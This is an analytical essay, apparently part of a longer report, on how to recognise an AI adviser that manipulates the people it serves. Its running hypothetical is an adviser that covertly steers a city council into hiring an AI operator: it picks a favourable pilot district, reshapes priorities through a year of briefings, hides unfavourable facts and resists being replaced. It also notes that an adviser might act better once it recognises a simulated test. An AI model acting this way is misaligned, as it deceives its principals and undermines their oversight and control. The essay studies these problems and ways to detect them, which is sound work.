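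Repeated exposure can also change what people want. In experiments published in 1968, the psychologist Robert Zajonc found that people rated nonsense words and unfamiliar characters more favourably the more often they had seen them. Habit also affects what people ask for. If every briefing opens with the cost per household and leaves the jobs figures to an appendix, councillors may start to ask about cost first and judge each other's proposals by it, even though they have the jobs figures too.

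As a toy model, suppose each weekly briefing closes 5% of the remaining gap between a councillor's priorities and the ones the adviser favours. After 52 weeks, about 7% of the original gap is left (0.95^52 ≈ 0.07). Whatever the councillors wanted in January, by December they want nearly what the adviser favours, and their vote is almost settled before they cast it.

But the 5% is invented, and the theory of rational choice provides no way to set it. The judge's ceiling of 60% follows from the laws of probability, which her beliefs have to obey, and the voting results follow from fixed rankings. No comparable rule determines how a reasonable person's priorities should respond to a year of briefings. They might hardly change, change sharply after one vivid story, or move the other way if the councillor feels pushed. Elster's distinction between two theories of rationality, which Mongin (1991)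 reviews, helps to explain the gap. Under the thin theory, a rational choice is the best one given a person's preferences and available options. Under the broad theory, the beliefs and preferences must also be rational themselves, which is much more demanding. The models of the judge and the voters both use the thin theory.

It is also harder to tell whether influence has benefited someone when it changes their aims. The judge's aim stays the same throughout, so we can count her mistakes against it and say that the prosecutor's investigation did not benefit her. A councillor whose aims have changed may be entirely satisfied with the vote by December's standards and appalled by January's. If wants could adapt without limit, any outcome would satisfy them.

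An outsider would also struggle to tell adaptation from learning. A councillor who cares more about bills than she did a year ago might have got used to the adviser's way of putting things, or met families who couldn't pay them. Adaptation isn't always bad, either. As Breakey notes in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, few writers would dismiss adapted wants altogether, and a person who never adjusted an ambition to the facts would have a miserable life.

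This route therefore has practical limits, but they are not guaranteed to hold. People hear from families, voters and newspapers as well as from the adviser, and some of their commitments are old and hard to change. Someone who stopped wanting a thing because it was out of reach may also want it again once it is available, so giving the council a costed plan for public repair would be a fair test. A written record of what the members wanted in January would at least show them that their wants had changed, though not whether they should regret the change.

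An adviser that works on beliefs can also gain a lot from a modest change in what people want. The adviser could win approval with the pilot scheme at most 60% of the time because the councillors would sign only if they were at least 50% sure. If a year of briefings about bills left them willing to sign at 40%, the limit would rise to 75%, and if they were willing to sign at 30%, they would do so without any pilot.

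## The case for judging control by whether people's wishes change the outcome

An adviser can pick the pilot district, set the order of motions or spend a year talking about bills without changing the council's right to vote. People value that right mainly because it gives them a say in what happens. If control means effective influence, we should therefore judge it by whether the councillors' wishes affected the outcome, not just by whether they could vote. Political theorists and economists worked out much of this argument decades before people began taking advice from chatbots.

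### Power over what people want

Political scientists once measured power by seeing who won open disputes. Robert Dahl did this in New Haven, Connecticut, found that different groups won on different issues, and concluded that no single elite ran the city. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected that powerful people can also keep a grievance off the agenda, so that it never becomes a dispute. Lukes (2005), in *Power*, first published in 1974, argued that both methods miss what he called the "supreme exercise of power", in which one person shapes what another wants so that no grievance or dispute arises.

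According to Lukes, anyone who says that power was at work is also claiming something about what would have happened otherwise. This is easy to establish in an open quarrel, because the loser has said what he wanted, but when nobody complains, an observer needs other evidence. Lukes's main example is Matthew Crenson's study of two neighbouring Indiana cities with similar populations and equally dirty air. East Chicago, which had several steel companies, passed pollution controls in 1949. Gary, which US Steel had built and still dominated, waited until 1962. The company hardly had to lobby. Its executives agreed with campaigners that the pollution was terrible and then did nothing, and for years its reputation was enough to stop anyone in Gary from raising the issue. Crenson also interviewed political leaders in 51 cities and found that air pollution tended to get less attention where industry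 had a reputation for power.

Both cities had the power to pass an ordinance, and both eventually did, so formal authority doesn't explain the thirteen years between the two ordinances. But Lukes's explanation assumes that people in Gary would rather not have breathed poison. He adds that this holds if clean air would not have meant losing their jobs, which is a lot to assume in a steel town.

People may also stay silent because they are hiding their objections. In a later encyclopedia entry, Lukes (2012) describes James Scott's argument that slaves, serfs and prisoners often only pretend to accept their position, and resist it where their masters can't see. Some of the councillors who voted for the AI operator might have disliked it but not wanted to seem old-fashioned in public. Their wishes would have made no difference to the outcome either. A secret ballot would have let them vote against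 the operator, but it wouldn't have helped a councillor whose wishes the adviser had already changed.

### Why a sensible boss signs what she is given

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority from real authority, which is effective control over decisions. Its model shows how a boss can lose real authority even if nobody lies to her or changes what she wants.

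A boss and her subordinate can carry out one of several projects, or none. The projects look alike until somebody investigates, and at least one would be so bad for her that she would rather do nothing than choose blindly. She has probability *E* of learning what every project is worth, and he has probability *e*. If she is informed, she picks her own favourite. If only he is informed, he proposes his favourite and she approves it, because on average it will benefit her. If neither is informed, nothing happens.

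She therefore approves his proposal while uninformed in (1 − *E*) × *e* of all cases. Suppose she is busy and informed only 20% of the time (*E* = 0.2), while he is informed 90% of the time (*e* = 0.9). She then makes the choice herself in 20% of cases and signs his proposal in 72% (0.8 × 0.9). In the remaining 8%, neither knows enough to act.

She is free to refuse, but signing is the right decision for her. Suppose there is a 50% chance that they have the same favourite, and that his favourite is worth nothing to her if they differ. If she signs, she gets her best project in 56% of cases, 20% through her own knowledge and 36% through his. If she refused everything she had not checked, she would get it in only 20%.

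A better adviser also gives her less reason to investigate the projects herself. If he is informed 90% of the time and prefers the same project as her 90% of the time, she will get her best project in 81% of the cases where she knows nothing. Becoming informed herself then adds only 19% of that project's value.

He may also prefer to keep her uninformed. Aghion and Tirole consider a subordinate who could make her investigation easier by telling her some of what he knows, but doing so raises the chance that she overrules him. In their model, if he is informed 90% of the time, he gains from telling her only if her favourite project would give him, on average, more than 90% of the benefit he gets from his own, so a capable adviser whose aims differ even moderately from hers does better by keeping quiet.

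Her formal authority can still help her when she is uninformed. If one of the serious projects would harm her and he can prove which one it is, she can refuse to sign until he has ruled it out. This works only if she can check the proof and has time to. Aghion and Tirole mention company directors who take no interest in the annual report until it arrives, and then usually have to approve it. They also point out that a boss can gain from interfering less, because her subordinate works harder when she is less likely to overrule him.

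The 72% figure alone does not measure how much influence she has lost. The subordinate in the model proposes what suits him, and would have proposed the same thing whatever she wanted. Another subordinate might work out what she wanted and propose that. She would sign just as many papers unread, but her wishes would determine their contents. To tell the two subordinates apart, we have to ask how their proposals would have changed if she had wanted something else.

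### Control over the things people care about

Chin and colleagues, writing recently on AI, similarly define control as setting and reliably achieving goals. They give the example of a farmer who has a great harvest but stays hungry because they can't cook. Commanding things is of little use to people who can't get what they want from them. Getting what one wants doesn't always show control either. The sun rises reliably and nearly everyone is glad of it, but nobody controls it, because it would rise even if people did nothing. Chin and colleagues call such a goal a foregone conclusion. A council vote that takes an adviser a year to arrange is not a foregone conclusion in this sense, but it may still come out the same whatever the councillors had wanted.

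If control includes setting goals, a council whose adviser replaced its goals could lose control even if it achieved all the new ones. On this view, people can also lose control without any AI gaining it, for example when fake evidence made with AI swamps the courts. Measuring people's influence on outcomes detects that kind of loss, which a search for a manipulator would miss.

This test can also detect gains in power. Bales argues that one party can become more able to do things without making anyone else less able, since curing cancer would give power to both the researcher and the patients. A council with a good adviser might achieve things that no earlier council could. Being told what to do is not always disempowering either. Bales borrows the example of an honourable basketball coach who sets the training and assigns positions with the players' consent and for their benefit.

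We also have to specify whose influence we mean. Bales uses "disenfranchisement" to mean a loss of influence by humanity as a whole, so a world run on one dictator's whims would not count, even though most people in it would have no influence. Chin and colleagues similarly hold that control is always relative to somebody and to some level of decision. A mayor could keep control of the water system after the council had lost it, and the council could lose control of the pumps while still setting the price of water.

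*Gradual Disempowerment* applies the same concern to whole states. In its scenario, elections continue and politicians still make the decisions, but they increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is. This could happen even if each politician had good reasons for taking the advice, as Aghion and Tirole's example of the boss shows.

### Comparing different starting wishes

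The AI safety researcher Alex Turner suggests a simple test for this kind of loss in a comment on Stuart Armstrong's post *Knowledge, manipulation, and free will*. Turner imagines asking an AI to help him buy shoes. If he would end up with blue shoes whatever he had wanted at the start, the AI is probably manipulating him. A better assistant would inform him and let his choice depend on his preferences.

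Suppose we could watch many councils decide whether to hire the AI operator, some with the adviser and some without. The figures here are invented.

| Councils that hire the operator | Wanted it at the start | Did not want it at the start | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the adviser | 90% | 10% | 80 points |
| With the adviser | 97% | 95% | 2 points |

The adviser reduces the difference a council's starting wish makes to the outcome from 80 percentage points to 2, leaving the wish with almost no effect.

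Counting satisfied councils could hide this. Suppose 95 councils in 100 wanted the operator from the start. Without the adviser, 90% of all councils get what they first wanted. With it, slightly more than 92% do, because the adviser makes the 95 a little more likely to get what they wanted and overrides nearly all the others. A survey would show an improvement, even though hardly any council could still have changed its result by wanting something different.

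The result of this test depends on which wishes we compare. An adviser might follow the council's wishes on pumps, prices and repairs, and steer the council only when it considered replacing the adviser. A tester who varied only the council's views on pumps would find nothing wrong. The test therefore has to include wishes that the adviser has reason to resist, most importantly the wish to replace the adviser. Turner, who writes as TurnTrout, later explained the benefits of corrigibility similarly, in terms of whether an AI suits the whole set of goals its overseers might turn out to have.

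### The poisoned glass

Good evidence can look like manipulation on this test. Guests at a party are choosing between wine and water. Without a warning, 90% of those who prefer wine would drink it, as would 10% of those who prefer water. Then the host truthfully announces that the wine is poisonous, and nobody drinks it. The difference between the two groups falls from 80 percentage points to zero, a larger drop than for the councils, even though the announcement saved lives.

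Lukes had trouble with the same kind of case and saw no way to resolve it. He was inclined to say both that rational persuasion is a form of power, because the persuader causes people to think what they otherwise would not have thought, and that it isn't, because they accept the reasons for themselves.

The best reply is to test whether people's deeper aims, not their passing wishes, change the outcome. The guests who fancied wine also wanted to live. Before the warning, that aim had no effect on what they chose, since a guest who wanted to die might have drunk the wine too. The warning made their choice depend on that aim instead of on a passing taste for wine, which they cared about far less. For the council, we would ask what would have happened if the members had cared more about public jobs than about water bills. Two councils that differed on this might well vote differently after honest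 briefings, but they would vote the same way after a year of steering.

Someone still has to decide which aims are deep. A councillor's attachment to public ownership might be a passing opinion about one contract or a lifelong conviction, and a tester free to classify it either way could judge any adviser manipulative or not. Lukes would let the people concerned decide, in conditions where the powerful party can't affect them. Byrnes, in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, considers a more demanding standard, the conclusion a person would reach with unlimited time and good conditions for reflection. An AI would be giving counsel if it moved the person towards that conclusion and manipulating if it moved the person away. Byrnes thinks this worth considering but has no idea how to train an AI to want something so abstract.

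Turner's test can also pass an adviser that it should fail. Suppose a flattering adviser finds out what each council wants and assures it that the facts support that choice. Every council that wanted the operator hires it, and no other council does. The difference rises to 100 points, higher than with no adviser, even though the councils have learned nothing about the operator and their judgement has had no effect on the outcome. A forger who sells a fake to someone who loves the artist would also pass, since the sale depends on what the victim wants.

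For this reason, a tester should vary the facts as well as the wishes. If the wine had been safe, an honest host would have kept quiet, and the guests who wanted wine would have drunk it. If the operator had been bad, an honest adviser would have said so, and a council that wanted reliable water would have rejected the operator. The flatterer and a host who always calls the wine poisonous both fail this version of the test.

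Even with these repairs, the test measures influence better than it detects wrongdoing. Another commenter replied to Turner that a shop assistant might truthfully tell a customer, "We only have blue shoes in stock". The customer then has no influence over the colour, but nobody has manipulated him. Turner said in reply to a different objection that he was offering his best current way of thinking about manipulation, not a watertight definition.

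### Predictable choices

Armstrong's post argues that a choice can still be ours even if an AI can predict it. Its example is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who in 1983 saw a satellite warning of five American missiles and disobeyed his orders by not passing it on. If he had free will when he made that decision, the fact that we now know the outcome doesn't change that.

Comparing what happens under different wishes gives the same result. A waiter may be certain that a regular customer will order fish, but if she wanted steak, she would order it and get it. The waiter can predict her choice from knowing her wishes, and the choice is still her own because it depends on them. In Armstrong's harder case, somebody gives Petrov porridge instead of eggs, knowing that this will settle what he does. If the porridge would have led to the same decision whatever Petrov had wanted the night before,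 it is steering under this test.

Byrnes goes further, arguing that the better we can model people, the less sense it makes to say that their choices originate with them, because even their deepest wishes have causes outside them. Effective influence requires only that outcomes vary with people's wishes, whatever caused those wishes. But the comparison still has to start from some set of wishes. January is a reasonable starting point for the council because the adviser arrived then. If it had been there for twenty years, or had taught the councillors at school, there would be no wishes from before its influence to start from.

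### Small shares of a large decision

Most people have very little influence over most public decisions, and usually nobody has wronged them. If the other eight members of a nine-seat council voted by tossing coins, the ninth member's vote would decide the result 27% of the time. If a million voters tossed coins, one more vote would decide about one election in 1,250. Real elections usually have a favourite, which makes the chance far smaller. Democracy might therefore seem to disempower nearly everyone who takes part in it, if we judge power by effective influence.

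The reply is to apply the test to the group instead of to each resident. If one resident had changed her mind about the water system, the outcome would have been the same, but if most residents had wanted something else, a working democracy should have produced a different outcome. A majority's preferences can run in a circle, which leaves no single thing that the group wants. Even so, a city where large shifts of opinion change policy is clearly different from one where they don't. An adviser could destroy the group's influence while reducing each resident's share of it by an amount too small to notice.

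A related problem is that a result can have more than one sufficient cause. Lukes describes two people who each do enough to change what a third person does. Neither made a difference, because the other was there, but both exercised power. If the operator's makers had also run a lobbying campaign that would have won the vote by itself, councils with and without the adviser would have voted the same way, and a simple comparison would show no effect from the adviser. The tester would have to remove the campaign as well.

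### Finding out what would have happened

Before Lukes's book appeared, other political scientists doubted that anyone could establish claims of this kind. Nelson Polsby, writing about theories of class, complained that an analyst who assigns "real" interests to a class can call its members deceived whenever they disagree with the analyst. Raymond Wolfinger added that when people don't act as a theory of their interests predicts, the theory may be wrong. Lukes replied that someone may have exercised power even if this is hard to prove. He suggested watching what people do when the pressure on them eases, as it did for the Czechs in 1968. Many Indians at the bottom of the caste system converted to religions that preached equality, which suggests that they had not freely accepted their place. He granted that such evidence is never conclusive.

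Unlike Crenson in Gary, researchers studying AI advisers can run copies of the same adviser with many simulated councils that differ only in what they want at the start, and see whether the votes still differ at the end. They would need to check the results against real cities, because simulated councillors may change their minds more or less easily than real ones, and an adviser might behave better if it recognised the simulation.

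The councillors would have trouble running the test themselves. A further reply to Turner pointed out that a manipulated person may also lose the ability to think of the alternatives that would reveal the manipulation. By December, a councillor might struggle to imagine having different priorities, and so be unable to say how she would have voted with them. Outsiders who do not get their information from the adviser would therefore have to run the test.

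## The case for identifying manipulation by how the influence works

Proving that the councillors' wishes made no difference to the vote would not prove that the adviser did anything wrong. Many philosophers therefore define manipulation by how the influence works. If they are right, an investigator could decide whether the adviser manipulated the council by reading a year of briefings and finding out how it chose what to put in them. The investigator would not first have to settle whether the AI operator was good for the city.

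Everyday judgements give this view some support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), in its 2026 revision, lists ten tactics Irving might use to get Tonya to change her plans. He might exaggerate, nag, sulk, make her feel guilty, or make her doubt her own judgement until she relies on his. Most people would call most of these manipulative, although the list leaves out what change he wants and whether it would be good for Tonya. But the entry adds that making Tonya feel guilty may not be manipulation if her plan is seriously immoral, which is awkward for this view.

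### Hidden influence

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum proposed in 2019 that manipulation is hidden influence, which people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. A surgeon who wants a patient to agree to an operation can say that 90% of patients survive it or that 10% die, and some evidence suggests that patients agree more often when they hear the survival rate. The patient hears a true figure and has no reason to suspect that its wording affected her, so she can't resist the influence or consent to it.

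Open guilt trips don't fit this account. In *Manipulation* (2025), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein imagines a father who urges his adult child to visit him somewhere remote, mentioning the years he spent raising the child and how little time he may have left. The child can see what he is doing and may book the flight anyway. Some philosophers reply that manipulators hide their intentions even when their methods are visible, but this father's intentions are obvious too.

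Susser and colleagues could call the guilt trip "pressure" and keep "manipulation" for hidden cases. An adviser that openly badgered the councillors until they gave in would then not count as manipulating them. This usage is consistent, but the council would need a second test for the badgering.

### Bypassing reason

On another account, manipulation bypasses a person's ability to reason. The standard example is a subliminal advertisement that makes people buy a drink without thinking about it. Such advertisements probably don't work nearly as well as people imagine. And if manipulation had to bypass reasoning that completely, none of Irving's ten tactics would count as manipulation.

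A looser version, which counts any influence that doesn't work through reasons as manipulation, is too broad. A job applicant who wears a good suit hopes to make an impression that one day's clothes can't justify, but hardly anyone calls that manipulation. Frightening pictures on cigarette packets may tell smokers nothing new, yet many people think they are fair.

The account also misses some cases. *An Elusive Concept* (Cohen, 2025) retells an example by the philosopher Moti Gorin. Jacques believes in God and thinks he would have no reason to live if God did not exist. His cousin James, who will inherit his money, finds the best arguments against God's existence and presents them, hoping that Jacques will kill himself. Jacques thinks the arguments over carefully, accepts them and kills himself. James did not bypass Jacques's reasoning, since his plan depended on Jacques reasoning well.

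Sunstein's earlier working definition, which Cohen quotes, was more flexible. It counts influence as manipulative to the extent that it "does not sufficiently engage or appeal to" people's capacity to reflect and deliberate. Because of the word "sufficiently", the definition doesn't have to count the applicant's suit as manipulative. It also fits a test case in Sunstein's 2025 book, in which a property company gets tenants to focus on the monthly rent and so overlook very high costs for water, power and repairs. Cohen objects that only social convention can determine how much reflection is sufficient. The James case is also a problem for this definition, because James fully engaged his cousin's reflection.

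In the 2025 book, Sunstein offers two accounts of manipulation and doubts that any single definition covers every case. He still thinks we can define manipulation before deciding whether it is wrong, since a doctor might manipulate a patient to protect the patient's health. He also proposes a legal right against some forms of manipulation, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks an approximate definition would be enough for that right.

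### Trickery and carelessness

On Robert Noggle's account, beliefs should be true, attention should go to what matters, and feelings should suit the situation, and a manipulator tries to make someone fall short of at least one of these standards. Shakespeare's Iago does all three to Othello, who ends up with false beliefs and a jealousy that nothing his wife has done could justify. The account can also explain why it may be acceptable to show smokers a frightening picture of lung disease, since their fear suits the danger. It also counts many guilt trips as manipulation, if the guilt is out of proportion.

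Nagging is harder for this account to explain, since a parent who buys a phone to get some peace need not believe anything false. Noggle (2025) now says that such pressure works by getting people to act against their better judgement, which is also a mistake, so on the revised account all manipulation works by inducing mistakes.

Cohen's counterexample involves no mistake. Daphne wants Gabby to choose option D over option A, and Gabby is indifferent between them. Daphne first recommends B, with good arguments. Once Gabby is used to B, C seems a sensible next step, and after C so does D. Gabby reasons well at each step and doesn't mind the result, but Cohen holds that Daphne has manipulated her by leading her through a plan she knew nothing about. The council's adviser could do the same by recommending a software trial, then a maintenance contract and finally the full handover. Noggle could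 reasonably deny that Gabby was manipulated, because she was given only good arguments. The council's case would be less innocent if the members had cared where the steps led, since they would have wanted to weigh the handover before agreeing to the trial.

Michael Klenk identifies manipulation by the influencer's carelessness. On his account, a manipulator uses a method of influence without caring whether it shows people reasons to do what he wants. If he gives good reasons, he does so because they happen to work. This seems to describe James, who would presumably have used a bad argument if Jacques had been likely to fall for it.

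The applicant's suit is also a problem for Klenk, because the applicant probably doesn't ask herself whether it gives the employer a reason to hire her. Another of Cohen's examples suggests that a careful person can manipulate too. Michael sincerely gives Rachel excellent advice, which is to take a master's degree. He plans to take one himself, but Rachel compulsively does the opposite of whatever he does, so he keeps his voice flat so that she won't guess his plan. Cohen thinks Michael is manipulating her, even though he cares a great deal that she acts on good reasons.

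### True statements chosen for their effect

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) points out that someone who wants to keep you off a flight can tell you about several recent plane crashes, all of them real. The order of true statements can matter too. In Cohen's example, a speaker describes a blunder to a listener who will immediately blame a particular colleague, and names the real culprit only a few sentences later. By then the listener is furious with the colleague, and the correction doesn't fully calm him. Noggle's account can count both cases as manipulation, because the fear and the anger don't suit the facts.

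The adviser's pilot scheme in the newest district, which even a bad operator would often pass, is a harder case. The location is in the report and any councillor could look up the age of the pipes, so the influence is not well hidden. The councillors weigh the result, so nothing bypasses their reason. A councillor who allows for the easy test and ends up 50% confident has the right level of confidence, so there is no fault on Noggle's account. That account applies only if she forgets to allow for the easy test and becomes too confident.

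Klenk's account applies either way, provided the adviser chose the district to get a yes vote and did not care what the pilot would teach the council. This is a strength, because it lets us condemn the adviser's conduct even if an alert councillor would have seen through it, much as a failed attempt at fraud is still dishonest. But an investigator would have to know why the adviser chose that district, and could not learn this from the report alone.

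Cohen concludes that neither the process of influence nor its result can define manipulation, and that people need a practical sense of what is manipulative before they can apply any of the definitions. In one case, David tells Dina about useful contacts she could meet at a party, hoping that she will bring a friend he likes. Cohen thinks this is manipulation if David approached Dina knowing that she was attracted to him, but not if she had asked for his advice. None of the definitions mentions who started the conversation. The philosopher Anne Barnhill suggests getting around this difficulty by identifying the feature of the influence that worries people and asking whether influence of that kind is a problem. An investigator could then report that the adviser deliberately picked an easy district, without first having to define manipulation.

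### How a want was formed

These accounts mostly deal with one act of influence at a time, but a year of briefings could change what councillors care about through hundreds of small acts, none of which looks bad by itself. Philosophers who study autonomy, or self-government, have asked instead what makes a desire a person's own.

Harry Frankfurt's influential 1971 answer was that people act freely when they act on wants they endorse. An addict who is glad to have the craving therefore acts freely in a way that one who hates it does not. Frankfurt later argued that it doesn't matter how the person came to endorse the want. By that standard the councillors act freely in December, since they want low bills and are content to want them. But if the adviser also changed the standards by which they judge their own wants, their approval is itself a result of the adviser's influence and isn't evidence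 that they act freely.

Alfred Mele illustrated this objection in *Autonomous Agents* (1995). Ann is a philosopher who has chosen over many years to put her work first. Her colleague Beth is just as talented but cares about other things too. Their dean has Beth brainwashed overnight, without her knowledge, so that she wakes up with Ann's values. Beth now endorses her devotion to work just as fully as Ann does. Mele thinks Beth is clearly less autonomous than Ann, which would mean that present endorsement isn't enough for autonomy. The brainwashers bypassed Beth's capacity to control her own mental life and left her with values she can't practically shed.

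In John Christman's version, published in 1991, a person's want is her own if she did not resist the way it developed, or would not have resisted had she paid attention to the process. Her ability to reflect must also have been unimpaired, and her reflection must be minimally rational and free of self-deception.

Mele's example is clearer than the council's case because brainwashing happens all at once. The councillors read the briefings, argued about them and could have objected, so it isn't obvious that the adviser bypassed their capacities. Christman's test is more useful here. Someone could show a councillor that the jobs figures moved to an appendix in March, and ask whether she would have accepted this at the time if she had known the purpose. If she were asked in December, her answer would reflect the priorities she held by then, so a note she wrote in January about what she would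 object to would be better evidence.

Historical accounts also have to explain why upbringing doesn't disqualify nearly everything people want, since small children can't reflect on how their parents shape them. Byrnes, who doubts that any wish truly originates with the person who has it, would take this objection further. A defender can answer that parents normally strengthen their children's ability to question what they're taught. The distinction is sound, but applying it to an adviser means judging whether a year of briefings made the councillors better or worse at questioning what they were told.

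### Four measures of an AI adviser

For AI systems, Carroll and colleagues sort the rival definitions along four axes, which are incentives, intent, covertness and harm.

A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so raises its reward during training. If the adviser's developers rewarded it whenever clients accepted its recommendations, it had an incentive to change the councillors. Engineers can map such incentives with causal diagrams, but they also need to look at the training data, because a model can pick up manipulative habits by imitating text from the internet. The time over which a system optimises matters too. No adviser could change a council's priorities in a single briefing, but one that optimised over a year would have far more opportunity. An incentive alone is weak evidence of manipulation, because a system may never learn to act on it.

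Carroll and colleagues use "intent" to mean that we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. They make no claim about whether it has a mind. One method they discuss is to change the circumstances and check whether the system adapts. Suppose the deciding vote passes from a councillor who worries about bills to one who worries about jobs. If the briefings then drop the savings and start to feature the operator's hiring plans, and a shift like this happens every time the deciding vote changes hands, it is unlikely to be chance. But an honest adviser would also answer a new member's questions, so the tester should check whether the briefings still include unfavourable facts about jobs.

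Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them. The councillors know that an AI writes their briefings but may not know how it chose the pilot district. Asking them is unreliable, because people can be mistaken about how a system works and tend to agree with whatever the question suggests. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires covertness, because influence people know about is persuasion if they accept it and coercion if they don't. The father's guilt trip fits neither description well, since his child may resent it and still go without being forced. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, treat covertness as a useful proxy that fails in cases like this one.

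To judge whether the adviser harmed the council, we need a baseline. If we use the council as it was in January, everything the members have learned since would count as damage. How they would have changed without the adviser is a fairer baseline, but "without the adviser" could mean with a human consultant, a rival company's AI or no advice at all. Someone would also have to judge which changes were for the worse, and Carroll and colleagues accept that such judgements will be politically contentious. They also reject the suggestion that we avoid these judgements by treating all intentional influence as manipulation, because that would condemn software that teaches pupils mathematics.

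Franklin and colleagues adopt a purer version of the process view, which leaves out harm. Under their definition, a system manipulates if it acts as though it were pursuing an incentive to change someone intentionally and covertly. An investigator could apply this definition to the adviser without having an opinion on public ownership of water.

### Manipulation without a human manipulator

Software might try out different notifications on a platform's users and keep whichever ones make them stay longer. It might settle on messages that exploit loneliness, although no employee chose them for that reason. If a person had picked the same messages on purpose, we would call it manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several ways to treat such a system. We could drop the requirement of intent, or keep it and conclude that the software doesn't manipulate anyone. In their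 2022 chapter on machines, Jessica Pepp and colleagues suggest that technologies can manipulate in a looser sense even if manipulation in the full sense requires intent. On Klenk's account, the software counts as a genuine manipulator if it operates without regard to whether it gives people reasons. We could also blame designers who took too little care to prevent the result.

Even among people, manipulation may not require a conscious plan. The philosopher Kate Manne describes Joan, who makes relatives who neglect her feel guilty by giving them extravagant presents. Manne thinks Joan is manipulating them, although she doesn't consciously intend to. Marcia Baron argues that it is enough to want someone to do something and be reckless about how one gets them to do it. Software that keeps using whatever methods work seems similar, if we can say that it wants anything.

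The looser sense is probably all the council needs to decide whether to replace its adviser, because the effect on the members is the same whether or not the adviser has a mind. It doesn't settle who is to blame. If the adviser has no intentions in the full sense, responsibility has to fall on the people who trained it, sold it or kept using it, and they may not have intended to manipulate anyone.

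### The European Union's ban

EU lawmakers had to settle these questions well enough to impose fines. Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act bans certain manipulative AI practices. The ban took effect on 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. Companies that break it can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, published the same month, explain how the Commission interprets the ban, but they don't bind the courts.

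The ban applies only if a system is on the market or in use and meets three further conditions. The first is that it uses subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive techniques. Despite the word "purposefully", no human has to have intended the manipulation. The guidelines cite Carroll and colleagues to support the point that a system can learn manipulative techniques from its training data. Merely incidental behaviour falls outside the ban if the provider has taken suitable precautions. The ban can still apply when people are aware of the influence but can't control or resist it, so the law does not limit manipulation to hidden influence.

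The technique must also distort behaviour, which means it must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. A system meets this condition if it has this effect or is likely to. Under the guidelines, which draw on consumer law here, even accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts the decision. The pilot in the newest district could therefore qualify, although lawful persuasion does not.

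The last condition is significant harm, actual or reasonably likely, to the person influenced or to anyone else. The main types are physical, psychological, financial and economic. The guidelines also mention wider harms to society, but mainly as something that may accompany the other types. If the AI operator poisoned the supply or ruined households with its charges, it would easily meet this condition. If the water stayed clean and bills fell, the ban would probably not apply, even if the adviser had steered the whole council. A defender of the process view need not object to the harm condition. Just as a state can decline to punish harmless lies without denying that they are lies, it can define manipulation by technique and fine only the harmful cases.

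A more serious gap concerns slow changes in what people want. Franklin and colleagues warned that the ban in Parliament's June 2023 draft protected behaviour but not preferences, so a system could alter someone's preferences now and affect their behaviour much later. The final text still refers to behaviour. The guidelines list the formation of opinions and beliefs among the things a system can impair, but a prosecutor would still have to connect a year of briefings to one vote and show that the council would otherwise have voted differently.

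Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, has a similar worry about therapy chatbots, which could worsen a user's state of mind over months of conversations that each seem insignificant. The guidelines partly address this by recognising that psychological harm can build up, and they give the example of a companion app that makes its users emotionally dependent. Other parts of the Act require that people be told they are talking to a machine, but Krook doubts this helps much and points to growing evidence that such labels can deepen people's trust in the machine.

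## The case that manipulation cannot be defined without a view of people's interests

The EU's ban applies only where manipulation does significant harm, so anyone who enforces it needs some idea of what is bad for people. Some AI safety researchers think defining manipulation also requires such an idea, because good advisers and manipulators often use the same methods.

Suppose a councillor plans to vote against the AI operator, mainly to protect public jobs. She believes the current utility cuts off about 50 households a year for unpaid bills and the operator would cut off about 200. The night before the vote, the adviser correctly tells her the utility cut off 400 last year, and she votes for the operator.

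If the operator really would cut off about 200 households, this looks like good advice. But suppose it would cut off 600, and the adviser knows this and keeps quiet. The adviser has still made her beliefs more accurate, since she is now right about the utility and no more wrong about the operator, yet she has picked the option that disconnects more households. Or suppose she has every figure right, but thinking about 400 households without water makes her care less about jobs. Whether the adviser has educated or manipulated her then seems to depend on whether that change was good.

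### The valet and the billionaire

In *The limits of corrigibility*, Armstrong (2018) imagines a valet whose employer, an ageing billionaire, is dividing his money among his grandnephews. The billionaire asks for the family photo albums to help him decide. He won't have time to look through them all, so the valet's choice of which ones to put on top will affect who inherits what. A representative selection seems fair, and one based on the billionaire's own criteria seems better still.

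But suppose the billionaire says he cares only about kindness, and the valet knows that he also values flattery and would admit it after gentle coaxing. Or suppose he is going senile and wants to decide as he would have in his prime, but misremembers what he was like then. To keep the billionaire in control, the valet must choose whether to serve the man he is now, the man he was or the man he thinks he was. If the billionaire asks to learn what makes a good charity, the valet could teach him to look for low administrative costs, or to care about health or animals. Any of these would fit the vague ideas he already has.

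Armstrong has made the same argument about explanation in general. Anyone who explains a complicated matter has to simplify it, leave things out, stress some points and choose an order, and a manipulator does the same. An explanation differs in that the listener ends up understanding the matter better. But if we reward an AI for producing understanding, we reward it for producing particular states of mind, which is what we feared in the first place.

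Armstrong thinks banning the obvious tricks would not be enough if an AI could "convince anyone of anything" in a pleasant one-hour conversation. He concludes that we have to judge an adviser by comparing what it has led someone to do, believe and value with an ideal version of that outcome. The AI would then have to work out most of what people truly value, and if it could do that, it might as well act on those values directly. He allows that it might only need to find a range of acceptable outcomes.

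One reply beneath the post is that motives matter more than outcomes. A valet who stresses administrative costs because they make charities easier for him to assess is failing his billionaire employer, but one who stresses them because he has noticed that his employer is frugal is helping. The distinction is sensible, but even a well-meaning valet needs some idea of what would help his employer before he can choose which lesson about charity to give.

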